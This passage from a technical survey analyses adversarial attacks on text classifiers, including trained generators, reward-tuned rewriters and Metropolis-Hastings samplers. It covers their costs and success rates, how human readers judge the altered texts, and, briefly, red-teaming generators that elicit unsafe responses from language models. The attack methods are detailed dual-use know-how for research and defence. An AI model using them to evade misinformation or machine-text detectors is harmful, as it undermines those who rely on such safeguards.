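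This may be because a generator has to find changes that work on many reviews, which favours words that any sentiment classifier would respond to. Greedy Attack can exploit a quirk in how one classifier reads one review, and another classifier may not share that quirk. But Gumbel Attack's original effect was also smaller, and a 25% drop in accuracy is easier to reproduce than a 75% drop.

### Training with and without gradients

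The procedure above needs the classifier's gradients during training, though not during the attack. The 2018 preprint offers an alternative that needs only output probabilities. For the replacement network, it maximises

log Σⱼ qⱼ tⱼ

at each chosen position. As before, tⱼ is the success probability when the attacker writes candidate wⱼ there, and qⱼ is the probability that the network gives that candidate. The attacker obtains every tⱼ by querying the classifier, and then needs gradients only through their own network. In effect, the generator learns to imitate the replacement stage of Greedy Attack.

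This objective suits the replacement network because maximizing it puts all the probability on the best word. The matching objective for positions is less suitable when k is more than 1. Even after correcting the reversed term noted earlier, maximizing it puts all the probability on the best position and does not determine how the others rank.

The preprint lists Gumbel Attack's suitability for black-box models as "Yes / No". The journal version changes this to "Yes", although both of its final objectives need gradients. An attacker without access to the target model's gradients could train the generator on a substitute classifier and rely on the attacks transferring to the target.

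### When training pays for itself

If T is the cost of training, S the cost of searching on one input and g the cost of running the generator on one input, the generator becomes cheaper after

N = T / (S − g)

inputs. Yang and colleagues do not give this calculation, but the preprint contains most of the numbers. The estimates below count one pass through the classifier as one query and set g to zero. They assume two networks trained for two epochs each, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

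For the film reviews, training takes 2 × 2 × 25,000 = 100,000 passes. Greedy Attack takes 1,400 queries per review, so it reaches the same total after about 70 reviews. However, the replacement network for the film reviews did not train well by gradient alone, because the relaxed draws were too noisy for so little data. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it first on the greedy objective for 1,000 reviews. At two positions and 500 candidates per review, this adds 1,000 × 2 × 500 = 1 million queries, which raises the training total to what Greedy Attack would use on nearly 800 reviews.

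| Data and changes | Training passes | Greedy Attack, queries per input | Break-even, inputs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 words, gradient only | 100,000 | 1,400 | 71 | 25,000 |
| Film reviews, 2 words, with greedy start | 1,100,000 | 1,400 | 786 | 25,000 |
| News, 5 characters | 480,000 | 625 | 768 | 7,600 |
| Yahoo! Answers, 2 words | 5,600,000 | 1,108 | 5,054 | 60,000 |

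All the test sets are well above the break-even point, which fits the measured times. The estimates are rough because a training pass also includes a backward pass through the classifier. If a training pass therefore takes three times as much compute as a query, the two figures for film reviews become about 210 and 930.

If an attacker trains the generator on the greedy objective alone, computing the scores for n reviews takes as many queries as running Greedy Attack on n reviews, so the break-even point is n further reviews. If 1,000 reviews are enough for training, the generator saves queries only when the attacker has more than 1,000 others to attack.

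These figures are per attempt, not per success. At a 75% success rate, Greedy Attack uses about 1,870 queries per success, so the 1.1 million queries that train the generator would produce about 590 successes by search. With a 25% success rate, the generator needs about 2,360 reviews to produce as many. It suits an attacker who has plenty of reviews and doesn't care which of them succeed, but not one who needs a particular review to fool the classifier.

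Yang and colleagues suggest combining their two attacks. One way is to run the generator first, check the result with one query, and run Greedy Attack only if the generator failed. At the success rates above, this uses an average of 1 + 0.75 × 1,400 = 1,051 queries per review and succeeds at least as often as Greedy Attack alone. It uses 349 fewer queries per review, so the reduction would equal all the queries used in training after about 3,150 reviews.

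### Why the generator misses attacks that search finds

One cause of the lower success rate is that a small network may be unable to represent the best change for every review. Training then has to compromise between reviews, and it can settle on a compromise that flips fewer labels. Suppose the network can treat a pair of two-label reviews in one of two ways. The first gives the stand-in for success a value of 0.3 on both reviews, and the second gives 0.9 on one and 0.05 on the other. Only the second flips a label. But the attacker maximises the average logarithm of these values, which is higher for the first because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is larger than 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. An attacker could measure the effect of such compromises by optimising the network's table further for individual reviews and counting how many more attacks succeed.

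Another limitation is that k, the number of words to change, must be chosen before training. With k = 2, the attack makes two changes to a review that needs only one and fails on a review that needs three, whereas Greedy Attack can keep changing words until the label flips. Yang and colleagues propose letting the generator learn how many positions to change. The fixed k can't explain the gap between 25% and 75%, though, because both attacks changed two words in that comparison.

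A generator can also collapse onto a few stock words. The journal version prints 15 successful Gumbel Attacks on Yahoo! Answers, each with two changed words, and in every example the same word replaces both originals. Seven use "bush", four "cup", two "jesus", one "windows" and one "song". Each word goes with one predicted topic, so "bush" always changes the prediction to politics and "cup" always changes it to sports. For example, the attack changes a question about the president of South Africa to begin "who is the current cup of south africa".

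Some of this repetition is good strategy. The printed examples of Greedy Attack, which searches separately for each question, also include "cup" three times and "bush" and "jesus" once each. But they use 11 different words in 14 questions. The best word therefore varies between questions, and a generator that always uses "bush" will miss some attacks. The generator was less repetitive on the film reviews, with seven different words in eight printed examples.

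If five words account for most of the attack's success, an attacker may not need the replacement network. Trying each word at the chosen positions would take only five queries. Comparing the generator with a fixed list like this would show how much it has learned about individual inputs. Defenders can also spot stock words easily once they know a few examples.

### Autoencoders and discriminators

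Later generators write a whole text instead of filling in a table. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a text into a list of numbers and a second network writes a text from those numbers and a label, such as "negative". Training rewards the second network for reproducing the original text and for making the victim classifier predict the wrong label, again using Gumbel-softmax.

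The generator can meet these two goals too easily, for example by writing negative words to make a classifier call a positive review negative. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues add a *discriminator* for each label, a network that learns to distinguish generated texts from real ones with that label, while the generator learns to fool it. This pairing is called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

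The generator can also produce reviews from scratch, starting from random numbers. Since there is no original review, an attack succeeds when the classifier's label differs from the one the generator was given. On short film reviews, removing the discriminators raised the success rate from 90.2% to 94.1%. But it reduced the share of valid examples from 75% to 15% in samples of 100 checked by hand.

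When altering existing reviews, the generator succeeded slightly more often than TextBugger, a search method that misspells words or swaps in synonyms (87.1% against 85.1% on the short reviews, and 92.8% against 90.5% on IMDB). It took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with TextBugger's 0.05. But training took about one hour for the short reviews and three for IMDB, so by the formula above the generator saves time only after 100,000 short reviews or 300,000 IMDB reviews. The datasets contain only 10,662 and 50,000 reviews, so an attacker would finish altering them sooner with TextBugger. The generator's speed matters mainly for writing new reviews in bulk.

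### Rewriters trained by reward

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) takes a language model that already paraphrases sentences and uses reinforcement learning to make it favor paraphrases that receive high rewards. The reward is larger the more a paraphrase lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, but it is zero if the paraphrase fails any of several automatic checks, such as similarity in meaning to the original sentence. A penalty also keeps the model close to the paraphraser it started from.

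Training uses the score-function estimator, which needs no gradients from the classifier. To reduce noise, the attacker subtracts the average reward for paraphrases of the same sentence, so the model learns from whether each paraphrase did better than average. This kind of rewriter also chooses each word based on the words before it, so it can learn both "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" without mixing them, which a table with independent rows cannot do.

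For each test sentence, the trained model generated 48 paraphrases, and the attack counted as a success if any of them fooled the classifier and passed the checks. The search methods' outputs had to pass the same checks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with queries per input in brackets.

| Attack | Film-review extracts | Financial news | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser | 14.5 (48) | 11.3 (48) | 42.2 (48) |
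| Trained rewriter | 85.5 (48) | 88.1 (48) | 95.8 (48) |
| Low-budget search | 65.2 (53) | 60.4 (76) | 88.5 (32) |
| High-budget search | 93.9 (976) | 91.2 (1,331) | 91.2 (150) |

With about 50 queries, the trained rewriter clearly beats the search. On question types it also beats the high-budget search, perhaps because it can rephrase a whole question while the search can only swap words. The figures for film reviews and financial news come from the best of three training runs, chosen on separate validation data. Results varied considerably between runs.

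Unlike Gumbel Attack, this method still needs queries to find out which of the 48 paraphrases work. On the film reviews, an average of 19.6 worked, so an attacker who picked one at random without checking would succeed about 41% of the time, far below the 85.5% in the table.

The query counts also leave out training. In each epoch, the attacker queries one paraphrase per training sentence to update the model and 48 more per sentence to update the average reward. With 5,000 sentences and ten epochs, for example, training would take 2.45 million queries. The high-budget search on film reviews needs 928 more queries per input than the rewriter, so the rewriter would use fewer queries overall only after about 2,640 inputs. On question types, the difference is only about 100 queries per input, so it would take about 24,000 inputs.

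The model also earned the reward in ways Roth and colleagues had not intended, such as writing very short sentences, inserting phone numbers and adding "nonetheless" at the end. Although they tightened the checks repeatedly during development, only 59% of the final examples in a small human evaluation kept their original label, compared with 50% for the high-budget search. With one method of sampling paraphrases, the text also became less varied as training went on, which resembles the collapse onto stock words. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) uses a similar reward but replaces the similarity check with a test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, because similarity scores can miss changes in what a sentence implies.

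### When the classifier changes or rations its queries

All the break-even calculations assume that the victim classifier stays the same. A generator trained against one version of the classifier may work badly on an updated one. Adversarial training keeps changing the classifier, so the defender has to keep training the generator too. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) does this for detectors of machine-written text. A scoring network picks the k most important tokens, much like Gumbel Attack's position network. It learns from the detector's predictions while the detector learns from the altered texts.

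An attacker may be unable to train a generator against a paid service. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which attacks misinformation detectors, avoids reinforcement learning because every training step needs a query, and commercial services charge for queries and limit their number. It instead uses a general language model that can already rewrite text and needs only a few attempts.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on detectors that return only "true" or "false" and allow ten queries per claim. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the instructions after each failure. The attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against detectors that use modern language models. Without the revisions, it succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92%, so most of the success came from the rewriting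 model's general ability rather than from anything it learned about the detector.

Word- and character-level search methods reached at most 3.90% against the same detectors. The comparison is uneven, though, because these methods need output probabilities, so Bethany and colleagues had to run them on substitute models and rely on the results transferring. The rewriting attack's success rates are well below the 85% or more that Roth and colleagues' rewriter achieved, but the victims and levels of access differ too much to say how much of that gap training would close. Because the rewriting attack needs no training, it is the natural choice for an attacker with only a few inputs.

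### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. In text, the noise can be masking, and the model learns to fill in the masked words over several steps. It can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas most language models generate text from left to right and use only the preceding words. This could suit attacks that change a few positions in the middle of a fixed text.

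So far there is little evidence on whether it does. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found only four papers that use diffusion to attack text or language models, compared with eighteen on image classifiers. They suggest adapting methods from images, but some of these methods make small changes to continuous values, so they would face the same gap between blends and real words as the relaxed attacks on tables.

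### Generators for varied test cases

Developers of language models also train generators to find inputs that lead a model to respond unsafely, and use these inputs for safety training. The inputs need to be varied, because a model trained on one kind of failure may still be open to others. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever earns the highest reward. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) instead trains a GFlowNet, a generator designed to produce each test case x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is its reward and Z is the sum of all rewards. A test case with half the highest reward should therefore appear half as often as the best one. In practice, these generators can also lose variety. *HarmAug* (2024) reports that this happens when the tested model refuses most requests, because rewards are then rare, and it follows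 the earlier paper in retraining the generator on the successes it has already found. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to estimating Z, a sum far too large to compute. They train on pairs of test cases instead, since the ratio of their probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards, and Z cancels out.

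## Sampling from a distribution that rewards both success and fluency

A trained GFlowNet generates outputs in proportion to their reward. An attacker can aim for the same result without training by giving each changed text a weight under a *target distribution* and sampling from that distribution with a random walk.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, built an attack called MHA on the target

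π(x′) = LM(x′) × C(ỹ | x′) / Z

where LM(x′) is the probability that a language model gives the whole text, and C(ỹ | x′) is the victim classifier's probability of a wrong label ỹ. The constant Z is the sum of this product over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text needs both factors to be high, so gibberish that fools the classifier gets little weight, and so does good prose that doesn't. (The logarithm of the product is a sum, which gives the target much the same shape as GBDA's objective, with its margin loss and fluency penalty.)

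Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible texts.

### Metropolis-Hastings

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm draws from a distribution without knowing Z:

1. Start from some text x, here the original.
2. Propose a changed text x′ at random. Write g(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x.
3. Compute the ratio r = π(x′) g(x | x′) / (π(x) g(x′ | x)).
4. If r is at least 1, move to x′. Otherwise move to x′ with probability r and stay at x with probability 1 − r. Then go back to step 2.

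Both π(x′) and π(x) contain the factor 1/Z, so it cancels.

Suppose a proposed text is half as likely as the current one under the language model, but raises the classifier's probability of the wrong label from 0.2 to 0.8. If each text is equally likely to be proposed from the other, the two g terms cancel and r = ½ × (0.8 / 0.2) = 2, so the attacker accepts the move. For the reverse move, r = ½, so the attacker accepts it half the time.

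These acceptance rates make the walk spend time at each text in proportion to its weight. The new text has twice the weight of the old one, so the walk should spend twice as long there. If it does, moves in the two directions balance, because the attacker is at the new text twice as often but is half as likely to accept a move away from it.

The g terms correct for proposals that favor one direction. If the attacker proposes moving from the old text to the new one ten times as often as the reverse, the walk would visit the new text too often without them. They multiply r by 1/10, which lowers it from 2 to 0.2.

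As the walk continues, the share of time it spends at each text approaches that text's probability under the target distribution. This requires a fixed target and a walk that can get from any text to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. The result doesn't determine how long the walk has to run.

### The price of fluency

Multiplying the two factors determines how much a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so raising it from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the weight by 100 at most. But one odd word can make a sentence a thousand times less likely under the language model, which outweighs even that gain. The new text then has 100/1,000 = 0.1 times the weight of the old one, so the attacker accepts the change one time in ten and always accepts the reverse change. If these were the only two texts, a correct sampler would spend 91% of its time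 on the one that fails to fool the classifier.

Exponents change the rate. With the target

LM(x′)ᵃ × C(ỹ | x′)ᵇ

setting a = 1 and b = 2 turns the hundredfold gain into a gain of 10,000, and the ratio becomes 10. Setting a = ½ and b = 1 shrinks the thousandfold loss to a factor of about 32, for a ratio of about 3. MHA in effect sets both exponents to 1, which is a choice like any other.

The MHA target distribution also doesn't depend on the original text. The walk starts there, but a long enough run would sample any fluent text to which the classifier assigns a label that is wrong for the original. If the classifier is accurate, that label is correct for most of the sampled texts. A fully converged MHA would therefore be a poor attack, so the method depends on stopping early.

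### MHA against a genetic attack

MHA works through the text one position at a time and proposes a replacement, an insertion or a deletion. For a replacement, it shortlists 30 words that fit the words before and after, then picks one with probability proportional to its weight under the target distribution. Scoring the shortlist takes 30 queries.

Taken literally, the acceptance test for replacements checks only whether the current word is among the 30 on the shortlist, an odd consequence that the paper does not discuss. The shortlist depends only on the surrounding words, so if the current word is on it, the proposal terms exactly offset the difference in weight and r = 1. If it isn't, the reverse move is impossible and r = 0.

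A second version uses the classifier's gradients, much as the swap score does, to favour shortlisted words that should raise the wrong label's probability. This version only replaces words.

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with an earlier genetic attack, using two victim models. One was an LSTM that classifies IMDB film reviews. The other was trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

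| Attack | IMDB success, % | IMDB queries | IMDB perplexity | SNLI success, % | SNLI queries | SNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 98.7 | 1,428 | 421 | 76.8 | 972 | 834 |
| MHA | 98.7 | 1,372 | 386 | 86.6 | 682 | 359 |
| MHA with gradients | 99.9 | 748 | 375 | 88.6 | 525 | 332 |

On IMDB, MHA without gradients is barely better than the genetic attack, but adding gradients nearly halves the number of queries. On SNLI, both versions clearly beat the genetic attack, and perplexity falls by more than half. But when three volunteers ranked 20 SNLI examples from 1 (most fluent) to 3, the gradient version came last with an average of 2.03, behind the genetic attack at 1.93 and plain MHA at 1.80. The sample is too small to settle the order, but the rankings don't support the large fluency gain suggested by perplexity.

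Some SNLI examples show the effect of leaving the original text out of the target distribution. In one, the premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second sentence reads "a male has a device near his mouth". MHA changed the second sentence to "a man has a device near his car". The model then correctly answered that the second sentence neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. For the film reviews, Zhang and colleagues prevented the most obvious changes of this kind by forbidding edits to sentiment words and negations.

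MHA stops at the first text that changes the label. At 30 queries per proposal, 748 queries allow about 25 proposals. IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so unless they were cut very short, a typical successful run ends before the walk has visited most positions. The output is the first success along a random path rather than a sample from π.

### Adding the factors instead of multiplying them

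Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, put the original text into the target and replaced the product with a sum:

π(x′) ∝ R(x′) + λ · Sem(x′, x)

Sem is an automatic score for similarity in meaning, and λ controls how much it counts. R is one minus the correct label's probability, but it stops rising once that probability falls to 1/K, where K is the number of labels. Beyond that point, only making the text more similar to the original can raise its weight in the distribution, so there is no benefit in sacrificing meaning for extra confidence in the wrong label.

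The sum causes a problem that the product avoids. With two labels and λ = 1, a good adversarial example with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while gibberish that fools the classifier and has no similarity to the original has a weight of 0.5. The good example is only 2.8 times as probable as any one piece of this gibberish, but the gibberish outnumbers good examples by billions to one, so it gets almost all of the probability. If there is no limit on length, the weights don't have a finite total, so the target is not a probability distribution.

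The attack works because it never gets near that limit. It starts from the original text and draws its proposals from BERT's predictions for a masked position and from words with similar embeddings. It chooses positions at random, favouring words whose deletion most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. It returns the successful text with the fewest changes.

Fraud's Bargain Attack had the highest or joint highest success rate in all eight combinations of classifier and dataset. On AG News it succeeded on 81.9% of inputs against a BERT-type classifier, compared with 76.8% for PWWS, a search that ranks words once and replaces them with WordNet synonyms. The same random changes without the acceptance test succeeded on only 21.4%. The evaluation counted only examples that stayed reasonably similar to the original and changed less than a quarter of the words, and an unchecked random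 walk soon drifts past those limits, so some form of selection is essential. The comparison doesn't show that random acceptance is better than keeping every improvement.

In an experiment on AG News with a different classifier, allowing insertions and deletions raised the success rate from 87.0% with replacements alone to 93.1% when 20% of proposals were insertions and 20% were deletions.

Ni and colleagues also prove that their proposals can turn any text into any other, by inserting all the new words and then removing all the old ones. They call this property aperiodicity, but that term means having no fixed cycle. The walk is also aperiodic, because a removal step often leaves the text unchanged. The problem with the convergence argument is the distribution it arrives at.

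### Sampling how many words to change

Reversible Jump Attack, by Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), again uses a product, here of the wrong-label probability and similarity to the original. It also samples the number of changed words. Ordinary Metropolis-Hastings is usually set up for objects of a fixed size, but the list of changed words varies in length. A *reversible jump* sampler moves between lengths and includes the probability of each jump in the acceptance ratio.

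At every step, the attacker proposes either changing one more word or restoring one already changed. Restoring is more likely when the changed words have a larger total saliency than the unchanged ones. A word's saliency is how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls when the attacker deletes that word. New words must be both suggested by a masked language model and among the synonyms from HowNet. A second procedure then tries to restore several changed words at once and to find better replacements for the rest.

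The printed formula makes the choice between the two kinds of step far too extreme. In the paper's ten-word example, "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", the saliencies add up to 50.1, of which "movie" accounts for 14.1. After a change to "movie", the formula gives a probability of about 3 in 10 billion for proposing to restore "movie". Because that probability enters the acceptance ratio for the original change, an attacker with 30 candidates for the word would accept the change less than once in 100,000 times, even if it raised the wrong-label probability a hundredfold. The experiments clearly did better, so the saliencies there were probably on a smaller scale, or the code departed from the formula.

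On a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion, Reversible Jump Attack succeeded on 97.1% of inputs against a BERT-type classifier and changed 8.5% of the words. The restoring procedure reduced the share of words changed to 7.1% and barely changed the success rate (97.3%). MHA succeeded on 77.1% of inputs and changed 10.2% of the words. Different candidate words may explain part of the gap between the attacks. In another experiment by Ni and colleagues, the full attack succeeded on 85.1% of inputs with HowNet alone and 93.8% with HowNet and the language model combined.

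Sampling with the restoring procedure took 56 seconds per text, compared with 0.7 seconds for PWWS, a simple ranked search. These timings are only a rough guide, because the same figure of 414.0 seconds appears in both the 2023 and 2024 papers for the same dataset, but is listed for a genetic attack in one and for MHA in the other.

### Leaving out part of the ratio

R&R, short for rewrite and rollback, departs from Metropolis-Hastings on purpose. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, give each text a score C with separate penalties for high perplexity, low similarity and failure to fool the classifier. The attacker accepts a proposed text x′ with probability

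min(1, exp(C(x′) − C(x)))

This treats exp(C) as the target, so the weights in the score work like the exponents described above. In the experiments, exp(C) falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 0.05 by which a text's similarity drops below 0.95, and by the same factor for each rise in perplexity equal to 20% of the original's. If the best wrong label is only a hundredth as probable as the correct one, exp(C) falls by a factor of 10,000. Fooling the classifier can therefore outweigh a considerable loss of fluency. The classifier penalty disappears once the label flips, so the attacker has no reason to make the wrong label even more probable.

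R&R's penalty for an odd word also depends on the length of the text, because perplexity is an average over words. Under MHA, replacing a word with one that is a thousand times less likely divides the text's weight in the target distribution by 1,000, whatever the text's length. Under R&R, if the other words' probabilities stay the same, the same replacement divides the weight by about 1,000 in an eight-word question but by only 2.4 in a 43-word news item.

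The acceptance rule omits both g terms. According to Xu and colleagues, this biases the walk towards texts with higher scores, which helps the attack. In a simple replacement, R&R masks three neighbouring words and fills the gap with words that suit the context and bring the meaning closer to the original. The proposal depends only on the original text and the unmasked words, so omitting the g terms effectively multiplies the target distribution by the proposal probabilities. Fluency and similarity therefore count twice, once when the attacker proposes words and again when the attacker accepts them.

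Every ten steps, a rollback undoes unnecessary edits. The rollback also breaks the rules of Metropolis-Hastings, since it has no matching reverse move. The attack runs on 50 copies of the text in parallel and returns the successful copy with the best score.

With a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, R&R's attacks on BERT succeeded for 54.1% of AG News items. CLARE, which also fills masked gaps with a language model, reached 28.8%, and TextFooler, a ranked search that uses synonyms, reached 16.8%. Across five datasets, R&R led CLARE by an average of 16.2 percentage points. On short movie reviews, R&R took 15.8 seconds per attack, about as long as CLARE, while TextFooler took 0.45 seconds.

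Xu and colleagues also replaced the random acceptance rule with a greedy one that accepts a rewrite only if it raises the score. The random rule had the higher success rate on both datasets they tried, one of news topics and one of fake news. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that accepting some rewrites that lower the score helps.

### When only the label is visible

All the attacks described so far need the classifier's probabilities. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) needs only its label and works with 50 to 1,000 queries per text. It first replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, then restores as many of the original words as it can. The sampler starts from this successful but clumsy example and tries to improve it.

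The target distribution is again a product of two factors. The first combines similarity, the reduction in the number of changed words, grammar and perplexity. The second stands in for the missing probabilities by giving more weight to changes at positions where earlier changes have often flipped the label. The attacker can compute both factors without querying the classifier, so a rejected proposal uses no query, which helps when queries are scarce.

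The table shows the percentage of words changed in attacks on BERT, for the smallest and largest query budgets. It compares the method with the best of four other label-only attacks.

| Data | Queries | LBA | Best other | Queries | LBA | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 150 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| AG News | 100 | 14.3 | 25.4 | 300 | 12.7 | 14.9 |
| Yelp | 200 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 600 | 6.6 | 11.3 |
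| IMDB | 400 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 8.8 |

LBA changes fewer words in every case, especially in long texts and with few queries. Its success rate is no higher, because all five attacks use the same method to find their first successful example, and the sampling improves only the quality of the result.

Guo and colleagues appeal to the convergence guarantee of Metropolis-Hastings, and write that their adaptive target "naturally satisfies" its condition as statistics accumulate. The guarantee does not cover LBA, because it applies to long runs and LBA's runs are very short. If the first example changes five words and each has ten synonyms besides the original, there are 161,051 possible texts, and an attacker with 50 queries can test at most 50 of them.

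The target also keeps changing, because each position's weight is the exponential of its number of label flips so far. If one position has 10 flips and another has 5, their weights differ by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. When the counts have doubled to 20 and 10, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the target becomes more lopsided as flips accumulate. The weight also depends on which position the attacker changed last, so the same text can have two different weights depending on how the walk reached it. The formula therefore does not define a distribution over texts, even with the flip counts held fixed.

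For g, LBA uses a function of similarity to the original text rather than the probability of proposing a text. The walk can change only the positions altered in the first example, so it can never reach an adversarial example that requires changing any other position.

None of this affects the measured results. LBA is a randomised search with a good rule for choosing which texts to query. An experiment on the short film reviews supports this reading, since adding the position weights raised the share of accepted texts that flipped the label from 21.8% to 28.8%.

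### Typical texts and best texts

A sampler and a search can use the same formula and return very different texts. Suppose one text has a weight of 100 and 10,000 others have a weight of 1 each. A search should return the first text, but a correct sampler returns it only about 1% of the time. The sampler usually returns one of the others, which are typical of the target distribution, because together they have 100 times as much weight.

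*Temperature* connects the two. Raising every weight to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, makes the differences larger when T is below 1. At T = 0.5, the best text has a weight of 10,000, equal to the combined weight of all the others, so the sampler returns it half the time. At T = 0.25, the sampler returns it 99.99% of the time. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text.

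Lowering the temperature also makes the sampler less likely to accept moves that lower the weight. A move with r = ½ at T = 1 has an acceptance probability of about 6% at T = 0.25. Near T = 0, the sampler accepts almost no such moves and becomes a greedy search that can get stuck. *Simulated annealing* therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

Accepting some bad steps matters when two changes help only together. In the earlier example, the first change lowers the stand-in for success from 0.3 to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.9. If all the versions are equally fluent, a sampler accepts the first change one time in three, and then always accepts the second. But the attacker still has to propose the right changes. With 400 positions and 500 equally likely candidates for each, the second change comes up about once in 200,000 proposals, and so does the move that undoes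 the first. Random acceptance lets the attacker get past the first change, which greedy search would reject, but it does not reduce the number of possible texts.

For images, the attacker can use the gradient to choose the direction of each step and then add random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses this method to sample from a distribution that is the product of two factors, one for misclassification and one for closeness to the original image.

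All five text attacks use their samplers to search. MHA returns the first success, and the others keep the best text they find. This suits an attacker who needs one adversarial example, for whom the lack of convergence is mostly harmless. It would matter to a defender who wanted to know what typical fluent attacks on a classifier look like, because the texts from these short runs also depend on where the walk started and which words it happened to propose.

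## Whether the changed input keeps its meaning and reads naturally

Many attackers rely on automatic scores for fluency and similarity, but whether an example is valid (keeps its correct label) or natural (reads like ordinary text) depends on how people read it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured both by asking readers to label each text and to say whether a person wrote it or a computer altered it.

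Keeping an input's meaning is a separate requirement from keeping its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. In film reviews, a new word often reverses the meaning of one sentence without changing the correct label of the whole review.

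### Four altered reviews

Yang and colleagues print many of their successful attacks, so a reader can check whether the classifier made a mistake or the correct label changed.

In one review, Gumbel Attack changed "not impressed" to "amazing impressed", and the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive. Most readers would still call the review negative, because the reviewer goes on to call the film "lackluster and dull". The example is valid because the classifier was wrong, but it isn't natural because the new sentence is nonsense.

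In another, Gumbel Attack replaced "disappointed" with "excellent", producing the unnatural phrase "excellent with the lack of menu screen for the DVD". This case is less clear because the original complaint was about the disc, not the film. The rest of the review praises the acting, criticises the script and recommends the film only to people who like its actors. "Positive" is a poor label for this review, but the original "negative" was debatable too, and some readers would call both versions neutral.

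Greedy Attack changes "fantastic" to "unconvincing", which reverses a reviewer's opinion of the cast. The reviewer still recommends the film to anyone who needs cheering up, so the label should stay positive and the classifier's switch to negative is an error. Some drop in its confidence is reasonable, though, because the review is now less favourable. The review also contradicts itself, since the "unconvincing" cast "know exactly how to play this spoof".

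Greedy Attack also produced the best of these examples. It replaced "ridiculous" with "outrageous" in a review that begins "very badly made film" and gives a score of 2 out of 10. The meaning hardly changes and the sentence reads well, but the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive.

The reviews average 326 words, which helps the attacker because one altered sentence rarely decides the correct label. In a one-line review such as "the cast is fantastic", changing "fantastic" to "unconvincing" would reverse that label.

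### Why a nearby word can be an opposite

In the journal version, Yang and colleagues required the GloVe embeddings of a word and its replacement to be at most 0.5 apart. They intended this limit to preserve the sentence's meaning, but it allowed "unconvincing" to replace "fantastic".

GloVe gives two words similar embeddings if they tend to occur near the same other words. Opposites often do, because people write both "a very good film" and "a very bad film". Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding counts how often a word occurs near "film", "acting" and "very", and that the counts are (40, 30, 50) for "good", (35, 32, 45) for "bad" and (1, 0, 2) for "dentist". The distance from "good" is 7.3 to "bad" and 68.7 to "dentist", so a filter that keeps only nearby words removes "dentist" and keeps "bad".

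Besides replacing some words with their opposites, the printed attacks replace "guess" with "glad" and "unique" with "example", which suggests that the threshold was loose.

Counter-fitted embeddings, used in the earlier search benchmark, are adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well a similarity threshold on these embeddings separates good replacements from bad ones. They counted a replacement as good if WordNet lists it as a synonym of the original word in the sense used in the text. On their measure, a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

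The filter scored 0.980 at excluding antonyms, so counter-fitting largely solves that problem. It scored only 0.627 at excluding synonyms of a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits but "urge" does not, although WordNet lists both as synonyms of "recommend". The filter scored 0.433, worse than random, at excluding other forms of the same word, such as "recommends". A stricter threshold therefore tends to keep ungrammatical word forms and discard real synonyms.

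Attackers who take candidates from BERT can again end up replacing a word with its opposite, because BERT predicts words that fit a gap, and both "good" and "bad" fit in "the acting was ___". In news items, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.06 to 0.09 WordNet antonyms among BERT's top 30 candidates, and none among the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space.

Measuring the similarity of whole sentences does not reliably catch these errors. Chiang and Lee did this with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even with ten words replaced by random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, while the minimum that attacks require is often about 0.85 or even lower.

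### How people labelled the altered texts

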